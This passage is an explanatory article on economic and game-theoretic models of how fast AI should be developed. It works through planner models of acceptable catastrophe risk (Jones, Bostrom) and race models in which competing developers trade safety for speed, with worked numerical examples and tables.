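A company that keeps so little of the value it creates will leave many useful things unbuilt. Suppose an AI tool for diagnosing rare diseases would cost $200 million to develop and would be worth $5 billion to patients. If the company's revenue were 2.2 percent of that value, it would take in $110 million and lose money. The company would build the tool only if it were worth more than $9 billion to patients. Delay harms people here too, but accident reports don't include the patients who go undiagnosed.

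Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is an average for a whole economy in which most companies had competitors. A developer without rivals could charge more and would probably keep a larger share, so the figure is best treated as a low estimate for AI.

Whether a developer is too hasty or too timid depends on how the two shares compare. Call the share of the benefit it keeps *b* and the share of the harm it bears *h*. Leaving aside development costs, the developer goes ahead if

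*b* × benefit > *h* × expected harm,

while the public would want it to go ahead whenever the benefit is greater than the expected harm. If *b* and *h* are equal, the two always agree, even if both shares are tiny.

The company worth $10 billion bears 1 percent of the harm in a trillion-dollar accident. If it keeps 2.2 percent of the benefit, it will release a system even when the benefit is only half the expected harm. In a $10 billion accident, it bears all of the harm if the courts work perfectly, so it will hold a system back unless the benefit is more than 45 times the expected harm. It switches from too cautious to too hasty when the possible accident would cost about $455 billion. In practice, courts rarely make companies pay for all the smaller harms, so the switch comes at a lower figure. Because the same company can be too cautious about modest dangers and reckless about enormous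 ones, a policy that simply speeds it up or slows it down will make one of these errors worse.

### Growth against catastrophe

Knowing which way a developer errs doesn't tell us how fast AI development should go. Economists approach that question by imagining a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, has the planner decide how many years to use an advanced AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person by a rate *g* and carries a hazard δ, the yearly chance of human extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

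δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level *c*. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a hazard of 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent and the planner should go on. At a hazard of 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and the planner should stop at once. Jones stresses that these hazards are invented.

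As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more, so *v* rises. At a hazard of 1 percent, the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, it takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate economists also commonly assume, it takes four and a half years. Consumption is then 57 percent higher, and the total risk of extinction is 4 percent.

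Under the second assumption, wealth can improve a person's life only up to a limit. On a scale where death is 0 and life in the United States today is 6, infinite wealth is 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, a single gamble for infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year even without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

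The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. If the same AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 7 to 30 percent, because the planner would be risking lives to lengthen lives. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI only makes people rich, since there is more future to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, since all future generations would live longer too. The 91 percent comes partly from assuming that the birth rate stays the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births a year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

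Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would reject this premise, and anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it also ends the future would accept less risk. Jones also leaves out the possibility that a delay makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) adds this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version, a pause is best for some parameter values.

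Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find reasons to go slowly, but different ones. Their planner doesn't mind risk as such, and the disaster in their model costs money instead of ending the world. At first nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to be harmful. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so waiting teaches the planner something. If a disaster does come, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to go back. The planner should let an industry adopt it when

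extra output now > yearly chance of getting stuck × value lost by getting stuck.

Suppose an industry's old technology produces 1 unit a year and its new one produces 1.5, with output growing by 1 percent a year under the old technology and 3 percent under the new. The planner discounts the future by 5 percent a year. After a disaster, the new technology does damage worth twice its output, so an industry stuck with it makes a net loss of 1.5 a year, which also grows by 3 percent. The industry loses the old output, worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25, and suffers net losses worth 1.5/(0.05 − 0.03) = 75, for a total loss of 100. The new technology adds 0.5 units of output now, so the industry should adopt it only if the yearly chance of getting stuck is below 0.5/100, or 0.5 percent.

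Suppose the planner initially sees a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, a disaster arrives at a rate of 10 percent a year, and half of the industries using the technology get stuck with it. An industry's yearly chance of getting stuck is then 1 percent, which is too high to justify adopting the technology immediately. That chance falls with each year that passes without a disaster, and the technology becomes more productive, so the industry should adopt it after five to six years.

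Faster progress can make it better to adopt a new technology later. If the technology grows by 4 percent instead of 3, the industry should wait about nine and a half years before adopting it. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, this is because the damage from misuse grows along with the technology's abilities, and because more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little.

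A company that counted only half of the damage would adopt the technology at once. It would value the loss from getting stuck at 25 instead of 100 and accept any yearly chance below 2 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong industries first. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the social media companies that spread it.

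Two of the model's assumptions favour this result. The first is that the planner learns about the dangers at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is doubtful for harms that only show up in use. The second is that the technology improves on its own, so nobody has to be paid to invent it. The model therefore leaves out Nordhaus's reason for thinking that companies move too slowly.

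### People now alive and people to come

The planner's answer also depends on whether future generations count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks only at the interests of people alive today. Bostrom, who also helped describe the unilateralist's curse, compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds people would live about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

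(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety research were making progress, launching after a delay would usually be better than either. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and research lowers that chance by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of waiting would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. During that year, about 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes, and 80 percent of them would have survived the launch, so about 2 percent of the population would lose the chance of a much longer life. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and Bostrom gets a best delay of only eight months. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years.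 Discounting future years of life by 3 percent lengthens the eight months to 2.6 years.

People alive today don't all have the same interest in speed. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so Bostrom expects both groups to prefer an earlier launch. The same reasoning applies to whoever runs the developer. By Bostrom's formula, a chief executive with 25 years left to live, who cares only about surviving, would launch at once at a risk of 20 percent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger risks than are best for humanity. It concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. A technique that makes a launch somewhat safer may persuade such an actor to stop waiting.

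Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but they can change the answer a great deal. If the future is vast, it matters little to its total value which generation reaches the age of superintelligence, as long as one does. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, a successful launch removes it, and safety research progresses as before, the best delay rises from eight months to 29 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 1 percent. If the chance is 1 percent a year, the best delay is only eight years. McAleese (2022) argues more generally in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk when AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to raise it when engineered diseases and other new technologies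 are the greater threat.

A developer's customers, shareholders and regulators are all alive now. Even a developer that served all of them perfectly could therefore move much faster than would be best if future people's interests also counted.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong complains that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it as a case for speed anyway. Bostrom replies that he doesn't, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but thinks that perspective is part of a more complicated view and is worth studying separately. He also warns in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy.

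The 97 percent figure is especially easy to misuse because it assumes that 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom himself notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. The figure also assumes that superintelligence would defeat ageing soon after a successful launch. In both Bostrom's model and Jones's, people accept a high risk mostly because they hope for much longer lives, so someone who expects AI to bring mainly wealth should accept far less risk.

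People alive today may also care about others. A grandmother might accept a delay that is bad for her because it is safer for her grandchildren. Bostrom thinks such feelings may roughly cancel out, since the grandchildren might accept more risk for her sake. Nothing similar offsets concern for people not yet born, which he acknowledges some living people have.

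## How does a race for first place reduce safety?

A developer with a rival may take risks it would refuse if it were alone, because precautions take time and the rival can use that time to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*, and many later papers build on their model.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, since only the winner's AI goes into use.

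Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and takes precautions of 0.8, for a score of 0.1. Team B is less capable, at 0.6, but takes precautions of only 0.3, so it scores 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent, compared with 20 percent if team A had won.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the team's *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

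### Two teams that don't know their own strength

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff |
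|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 68% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 41% | 0.24 |

If both teams take full precautions, each can expect a payoff of 0.5. A can do better by cutting its precautions to 0.8, because it then wins more often and most of its victories are still safe. B has the same reason to cut, and the cuts continue until both teams' precautions are at 0.5. At that point neither team gains by changing its precautions, because cutting further would cause too many disasters to be worth the extra victories, and taking more care would lose too many races. Each team is as likely to win as it was at the start, but half of all races now end in disaster.

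The general formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a very small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's own victories less safe, which costs ε times its chance of winning, 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss are equal when

*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a maximum capability of 2 instead of 1, both teams in the example would take full precautions. Differences in capability would then decide more of the races, so cutting corners would win fewer of them.

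### Why the teams are in conflict

If enmity is zero, a team's payoff is the chance that the winner is safe. When all teams take full precautions, each gets the highest possible payoff, 1, so none can gain by taking fewer, even though they are still racing. The danger therefore comes from how each team values a rival's success.

Sharing the winnings would give each team a stake in the other's safe victory. If each team in the example promised the other a quarter of its winnings, a safe victory would be worth 0.75 to the winner and 0.25 to the loser. On the model's scale, that is an enmity of two thirds, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 25 percent. Promising a third would reduce that risk to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams into joint projects.

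Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9, then losing is a tenth of the way from winning to disaster, and the team's enmity is 0.1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, says a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may not be worth much and because a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

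*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a disaster can be worse than losing, and presents this as new. The original model already allowed much of this if enmity was set low. A bigger change is that players can only race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Some of the games in the new model are stag hunts.

### What the teams know about one another

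Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information).

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. A team's safety level is its capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1, capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 has a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1 has a safety level of 0.5.

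With public information, the leader's precautions depend on its advantage over the team in second place. Suppose A leads B by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and A takes precautions of 0.6. To win, B would have to cut its own precautions to just under 0.3, so it could expect about 0.3 from winning. If it lets A win, it gets 0.5 in the 60 percent of cases where A's AI is safe, for an expected 0.3. B therefore has no reason to undercut A. But if A took precautions of 0.8, B could win with precautions of almost 0.5 and expect more than the 0.4 it would get by letting A win. The leader's safety is its advantage divided by enmity, again up to 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions.

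The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest in every row of the table when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take risks. Letting each team know only its own capability is sometimes safer than letting every team know everyone's, and sometimes more dangerous. When teams know only their own, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the teams are weak. When they know everyone's capability, the race is risky whenever the top two teams are close. Both situations become rarer as the maximum capability rises, but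 the chance that all the teams are weak falls faster.

Private information is also an exception to the rule that danger disappears as enmity does. In the example with a maximum capability of 1, the formula still gives a risk of about a third when enmity is close to zero. Weak teams take few precautions, and if a stronger team took many more, it would lose to a less careful team, making the outcome less safe.

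In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, much as weak teams do in the model. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model of international competition, a country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country is not very capable.

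### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a team with a lead of *k* points in score wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *k*)),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At a decisiveness of 0, every race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 6, and more than 99 percent of the time at 50.

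A race is more decisive when small leads settle who wins. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities (public information) than to know only their own (private information), unless decisiveness is high. In a highly decisive race, two teams that know they are nearly level will both cut their precautions drastically. When luck plays a larger part, such cuts gain them little and they quickly become more careful, while weak teams that know only their own capability become careful more slowly. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is above 6.

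Whether AI developers should reveal their progress therefore depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify and look instead at how confident people sounded about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build a bomb, and the United States greatly increased its spending on the project. Edward Teller had feared that such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely before the Trinity test went ahead, so the test isn't a clear case of abandoning safety to win.

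Emery-Xu and colleagues' other examples fit the model more loosely. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A country can therefore race hard because it wrongly thinks it is behind. But this race led to a larger arsenal, while the model is about a technology that fails because its makers skipped precautions. The space race is their example of close rivals who can see each other's progress. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States failed to launch a satellite in December before succeeding in January. That failure was not a disaster for everyone, as a failure in the model would be.

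They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a losing team may run dangerous tests too. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, safety in the two-team example without information falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the highest score always wins. Safety is then a public good. Each team's precautions set it back in the race as much as before but provide only half of the safety, so both teams take fewer precautions.

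### Adding developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or if every team knows all of them. In the example without information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because all five teams are very unlikely to be weak. If the teams also knew each other's capabilities, the same increase in teams would raise the risk from 10 to 22 percent.

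Each new team in this model brings its own capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does finish first. They find that when there are more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence tends to arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

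*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), an earlier version of this work, describes two opposing effects of adding rivals. A firm with more rivals has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, so it has less incentive to race. But its haste can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so it worries less about the danger of rushing. The firms' combined speed rises with the number of rivals, even though each firm has less to spend.

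A much simpler game has the same pattern. Suppose each developer spends a share *x* of its resources on speed. Its chance of arriving first is proportional to what it spends on speed, and if it arrives first, it causes a disaster with probability *x*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every developer 1. With *n* equal developers, each spends (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its resources on speed.

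| Developers | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Each developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | −0.24 |

With four developers, each can expect to lose from the race. But if one dropped out and the others carried on as before, it would expect to lose 0.27, because it would still face their 27 percent chance of disaster with no chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical market size in their model, above which firms keep racing even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

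The critical size also matters for proposals to limit computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the technology safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution can get its competitors to slow down. This agrees with the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, where A's best level of safety is 0.5 if B's is 0.5 but about 0.8 if B takes full precautions.

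Polborn (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, all players end up equally reckless, and the most reckless one determines which levels of recklessness are possible in equilibrium. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. The theory therefore better supports the claim that having any rival is dangerous than the claim that a fifth rival is worse than a fourth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to measure how much of the haste comes from the contest itself.

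### Is there a finishing line, and does the winner take everything?

The race that Armstrong and colleagues describe ends when somebody builds the first AI. Askell and colleagues call the case for such an endpoint speculative, and say that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. The companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially if they were close together. But Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that perpetual races tend to leave one company firmly in the lead, and the further ahead it is, the less it gains by giving up safety for speed.

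A race without a finishing line also gives developers time to react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that everyone makes one irreversible decision in the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time. Holding back can be an equilibrium if the danger is great enough, though it is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

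Being first may also be worth less than it is in the models. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages: a company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. But a company that comes later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. Some economists argue that the advantages of coming later are often larger. Askell and colleagues don't predict which will be larger for AI. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

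In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage from finishing first has the same effect as lower enmity. If second place were worth 60 percent as much as first, enmity would be 0.4. The two teams would then take full precautions if they knew nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. If they knew each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster would still be 35 percent, about half its level at an enmity of 1.

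Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead companies to release AI too early if being first is profitable. It can also lead them to wait too long, in order to learn from a rival's experience, if coming second has enough advantages. They measure both errors against the timing that would maximise the companies' joint profits. A race to the bottom is more likely when the companies' technologies are more alike.

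*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence could completely dominate the losers. Even if it couldn't, developers might race because they think it could. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the leading AI companies as rational actors who believe that the winner will more or less decide the fate of humanity. Persuading them that winning is worth less than they think could therefore make the race safer without any change in the technology.

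### Does safety always cost speed?

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer must give up some speed to gain any extra safety. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that much safety work is hard to separate from making a better product. Customers want a system that does what they ask, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident.

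Suppose the first 0.6 of precautions in the two-team example do not slow either team down, because customers demand them anyway. Neither team would gain by going below 0.6, so the chance of disaster would be 40 percent instead of 50. The teams would still skip the remaining precautions, because those slow them down.

If those remaining precautions are the ones that prevent catastrophes, competition for customers will do little to reduce the worst risks. The insurance paper argues that AI companies work hard on everyday reliability but neglect the research needed to investigate and reduce catastrophic risks. As evidence, it cites a growing number of reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

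## When is a race a dilemma for the developers themselves?

A race is a dilemma for the developers only if hurrying leaves them all worse off, which depends on how likely a setback is and how much time and money the precautions take. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model to work out when a race is a dilemma.

In the model, two developers need the same number of steps to reach a prize. A safe developer takes one step per round. An unsafe one skips safety precautions, which saves their cost and lets it move *s* times as fast. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and they share it if they finish together. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything, and one that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. In the main version, a setback harms only the developer that caused it.

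Han and colleagues count payoffs per round. If *s* is 1.5, two unsafe developers reach the prize in two thirds of the time that two safe developers take, so without a setback each earns 1.5 times as much per round as a safe developer with a safe rival. The table sets the payoff of two safe developers at 1 each and leaves out income from products sold along the way, which hardly matters when the prize is large and close.

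| Risk of setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |

At a risk of 20 percent, the developers are in a deadlock, and at 50 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 and 90 percent they are in a stag hunt, because a developer facing a safe rival does best to be safe too. At 70 percent, a developer should be safe only if it thinks its rival is more than 82 percent likely to be safe, but at 90 percent that threshold falls to 18 percent.

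Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means that *p* is below

1 − 1/*s*,

or 33 percent at a speed of 1.5. Below that level, the developers have no dilemma.

To find out which behaviour takes over, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, with occasional mistakes and experiments. In such a population, safe play spreads if it would be the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer then gets 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while an unsafe one gets either 2*s*(1 − *p*) or *s*(1 − *p*). Safe play therefore spreads when *p* is above

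1 − 1/(3*s*),

or 78 percent.

Han and colleagues call the range of risk below 33 percent the innovation zone and the range above 78 percent the compliance zone, where safe play spreads without a regulator. Between them is the dilemma zone, where unsafe play takes over even though everyone earns less as a result. This zone includes two different games. In the first, from 33 to 67 percent, a developer gains by being unsafe even if it knows its rival is safe, so reassurance can't help. In the second, from 67 to 78 percent, a developer would be safe if it trusted its rival to be safe, but too few developers have that trust.

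A greater speed advantage raises both thresholds. If unsafe developers were three times as fast as safe ones, the dilemma zone would run from 67 to 89 percent. At a risk of 60 percent, raising the advantage from 1.5 to 3 would end the dilemma, but only because both developers would then prefer haste. Adding developers raises only the upper threshold, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that takes the prize from all the safe ones. With five developers and a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent.

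The simulated developers can also play safe in the first round and then copy whatever the rival did last. This kind of retaliation often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because the copier reacts one round late, stays behind and loses the prize.

### What the zones count

The 33 percent threshold depends on counting payoffs per round. If developers cared about their total winnings instead, two unsafe developers would gain only a small saving on precautions, because they would share the same prize as two safe ones and also risk losing it. The innovation zone would then almost disappear. Counting per round makes sense for a company that can start another race of equal value as soon as one ends, as a maker of ordinary software might. It fits less well if the prize is being first to build artificial general intelligence, which can happen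 only once.

Han and colleagues use "social welfare" to mean the average payoff of the model's population, which consists entirely of developers. They warn that enforcing safety in the innovation zone would reduce social welfare. That is correct on their definition, but it isn't enough to decide whether a government should regulate. At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers together gain 0.4 more per round than two safe ones. If their haste harms outsiders by more than 0.4 per round, society is best off when both are safe, even though both developers would object. In a supplement, Han and colleagues examine setbacks that also harm the other racers. Adding this harm doesn't change the thresholds for short races, and the analysis still leaves out everyone outside the race.

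*AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article in The Conversation in which members of the team explain their work to general readers, says there are hundreds of AI races, including races to produce digital marketing and to pair AI with military hardware. Two such races could fall in the same zone because they have the same speed advantage and the same risk to the racers, even though a failure wastes an advertiser's money in one and kills people in the other.

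### Too careful for their own good

If the prize is very distant, developers earn mainly from what they sell along the way. Han and colleagues give an example in which two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before allowing for the risk of a setback. Both developers do better by being unsafe if that risk is below 50 percent. But if nobody detects unsafe play, developers who start safe and then copy their rivals can compete with unsafe ones once the risk reaches 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the population can therefore settle on safe play even though all its members would earn more by being unsafe. The developers then have a collective action problem among themselves in which cooperating means taking more risk, and Han and colleagues suggest promoting risk-taking in this range.

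This result depends on a doubtful entry in the model's payoff table. A copier that meets an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round but the first, yet the table doesn't reduce its payoff for the risk of a setback. At a risk of 40 percent, the copier earns about 2 per round while its rival earns 1.2. If the copier faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be at 50 percent and the problem would disappear. The thresholds are also equal in the supplement's version, where a setback harms both racers equally. The case for encouraging risk in long races is therefore much weaker than the case for a dilemma in short ones.

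### A race made of Deadlocks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, turns this kind of race into a game for real people. In each round, two players divide a market worth 4 points. A player who plays safe loses 1 point and moves forward one step, while a player who plays unsafe loses nothing and moves one and a half. After any such loss, two safe players earn 1 point each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end wins 100 points, and if the players are level, each gets 50.

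A player's risk of losing everything equals the share of rounds it played unsafely times a maximum risk that the experimenters set. Only a winner or joint winner faces this risk, so players who finish behind keep their earnings from the rounds however unsafely they played.

Each round is Deadlock, but over the whole race both players do better if both play safe, once the maximum risk is above about 13 percent (see the first section). A player who plays safe for nine rounds gives up 9 points and protects the 68 points that an unsafe player risks losing. The threshold is well below the 33 percent of the earlier model because the race lasts the same number of rounds whether or not the players hurry, so two safe players don't wait longer for the prize.

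The table shows a player's expected payoff at the three maximum risks used in the experiment, if each player had to choose at the start to be always safe or always unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, the whole race is Deadlock as well. At 60 and 90 percent, it is a stag hunt. At 60 percent, a player should be safe if it thinks its rival is more than 68 percent likely to be safe. At 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only between 13 and about 51 percent, a range the experiment didn't test.

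Real players can change their minds from round to round, which makes mutual safety harder to sustain. Suppose a rival is always safe, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. It can expect 99 points instead of 59. Both players can see this, so a player who promises to be safe whatever happens gives its rival a reason to overtake it.

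Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also consider players who start either safe or unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe play is then the equilibrium at 10 and 60 percent risk. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and copy. A copier who meets a rival who always plays unsafe stays half a step behind, earns about 17 points from the rounds and never faces the setback, whereas two players who always play unsafe expect 7 points each. Deliberately losing is better here because only the winner can suffer the setback, but it would give no such protection from a catastrophe that harms everybody.

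### Adding outsiders to the 10 percent case

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players expect a combined 122.4 points, and two safe players expect 118. The players' combined payoff is therefore highest when both are unsafe, 4.4 points above what they expect when both are safe. If unsafe play harms outsiders by more than 4.4 points on average, players and outsiders together do better when both players are safe.

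Suppose outsiders lose something only when a player has a setback. Two unsafe players who finish level each have a 10 percent chance of a setback, so a race has 0.2 setbacks on average. A loss to outsiders of more than 22 points per setback, less than a quarter of the prize, would then reverse the verdict. If the maximum risk were 1 percent, the loss would have to exceed 832 points, more than eight times the prize. The players would willingly run the 1 percent risk, but whether the public should let them depends on how much a setback would harm everyone else.

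These figures leave out anything outsiders gain from faster progress. Over nine rounds, two unsafe players advance 13.5 steps each, while two safe players advance only 9 each.

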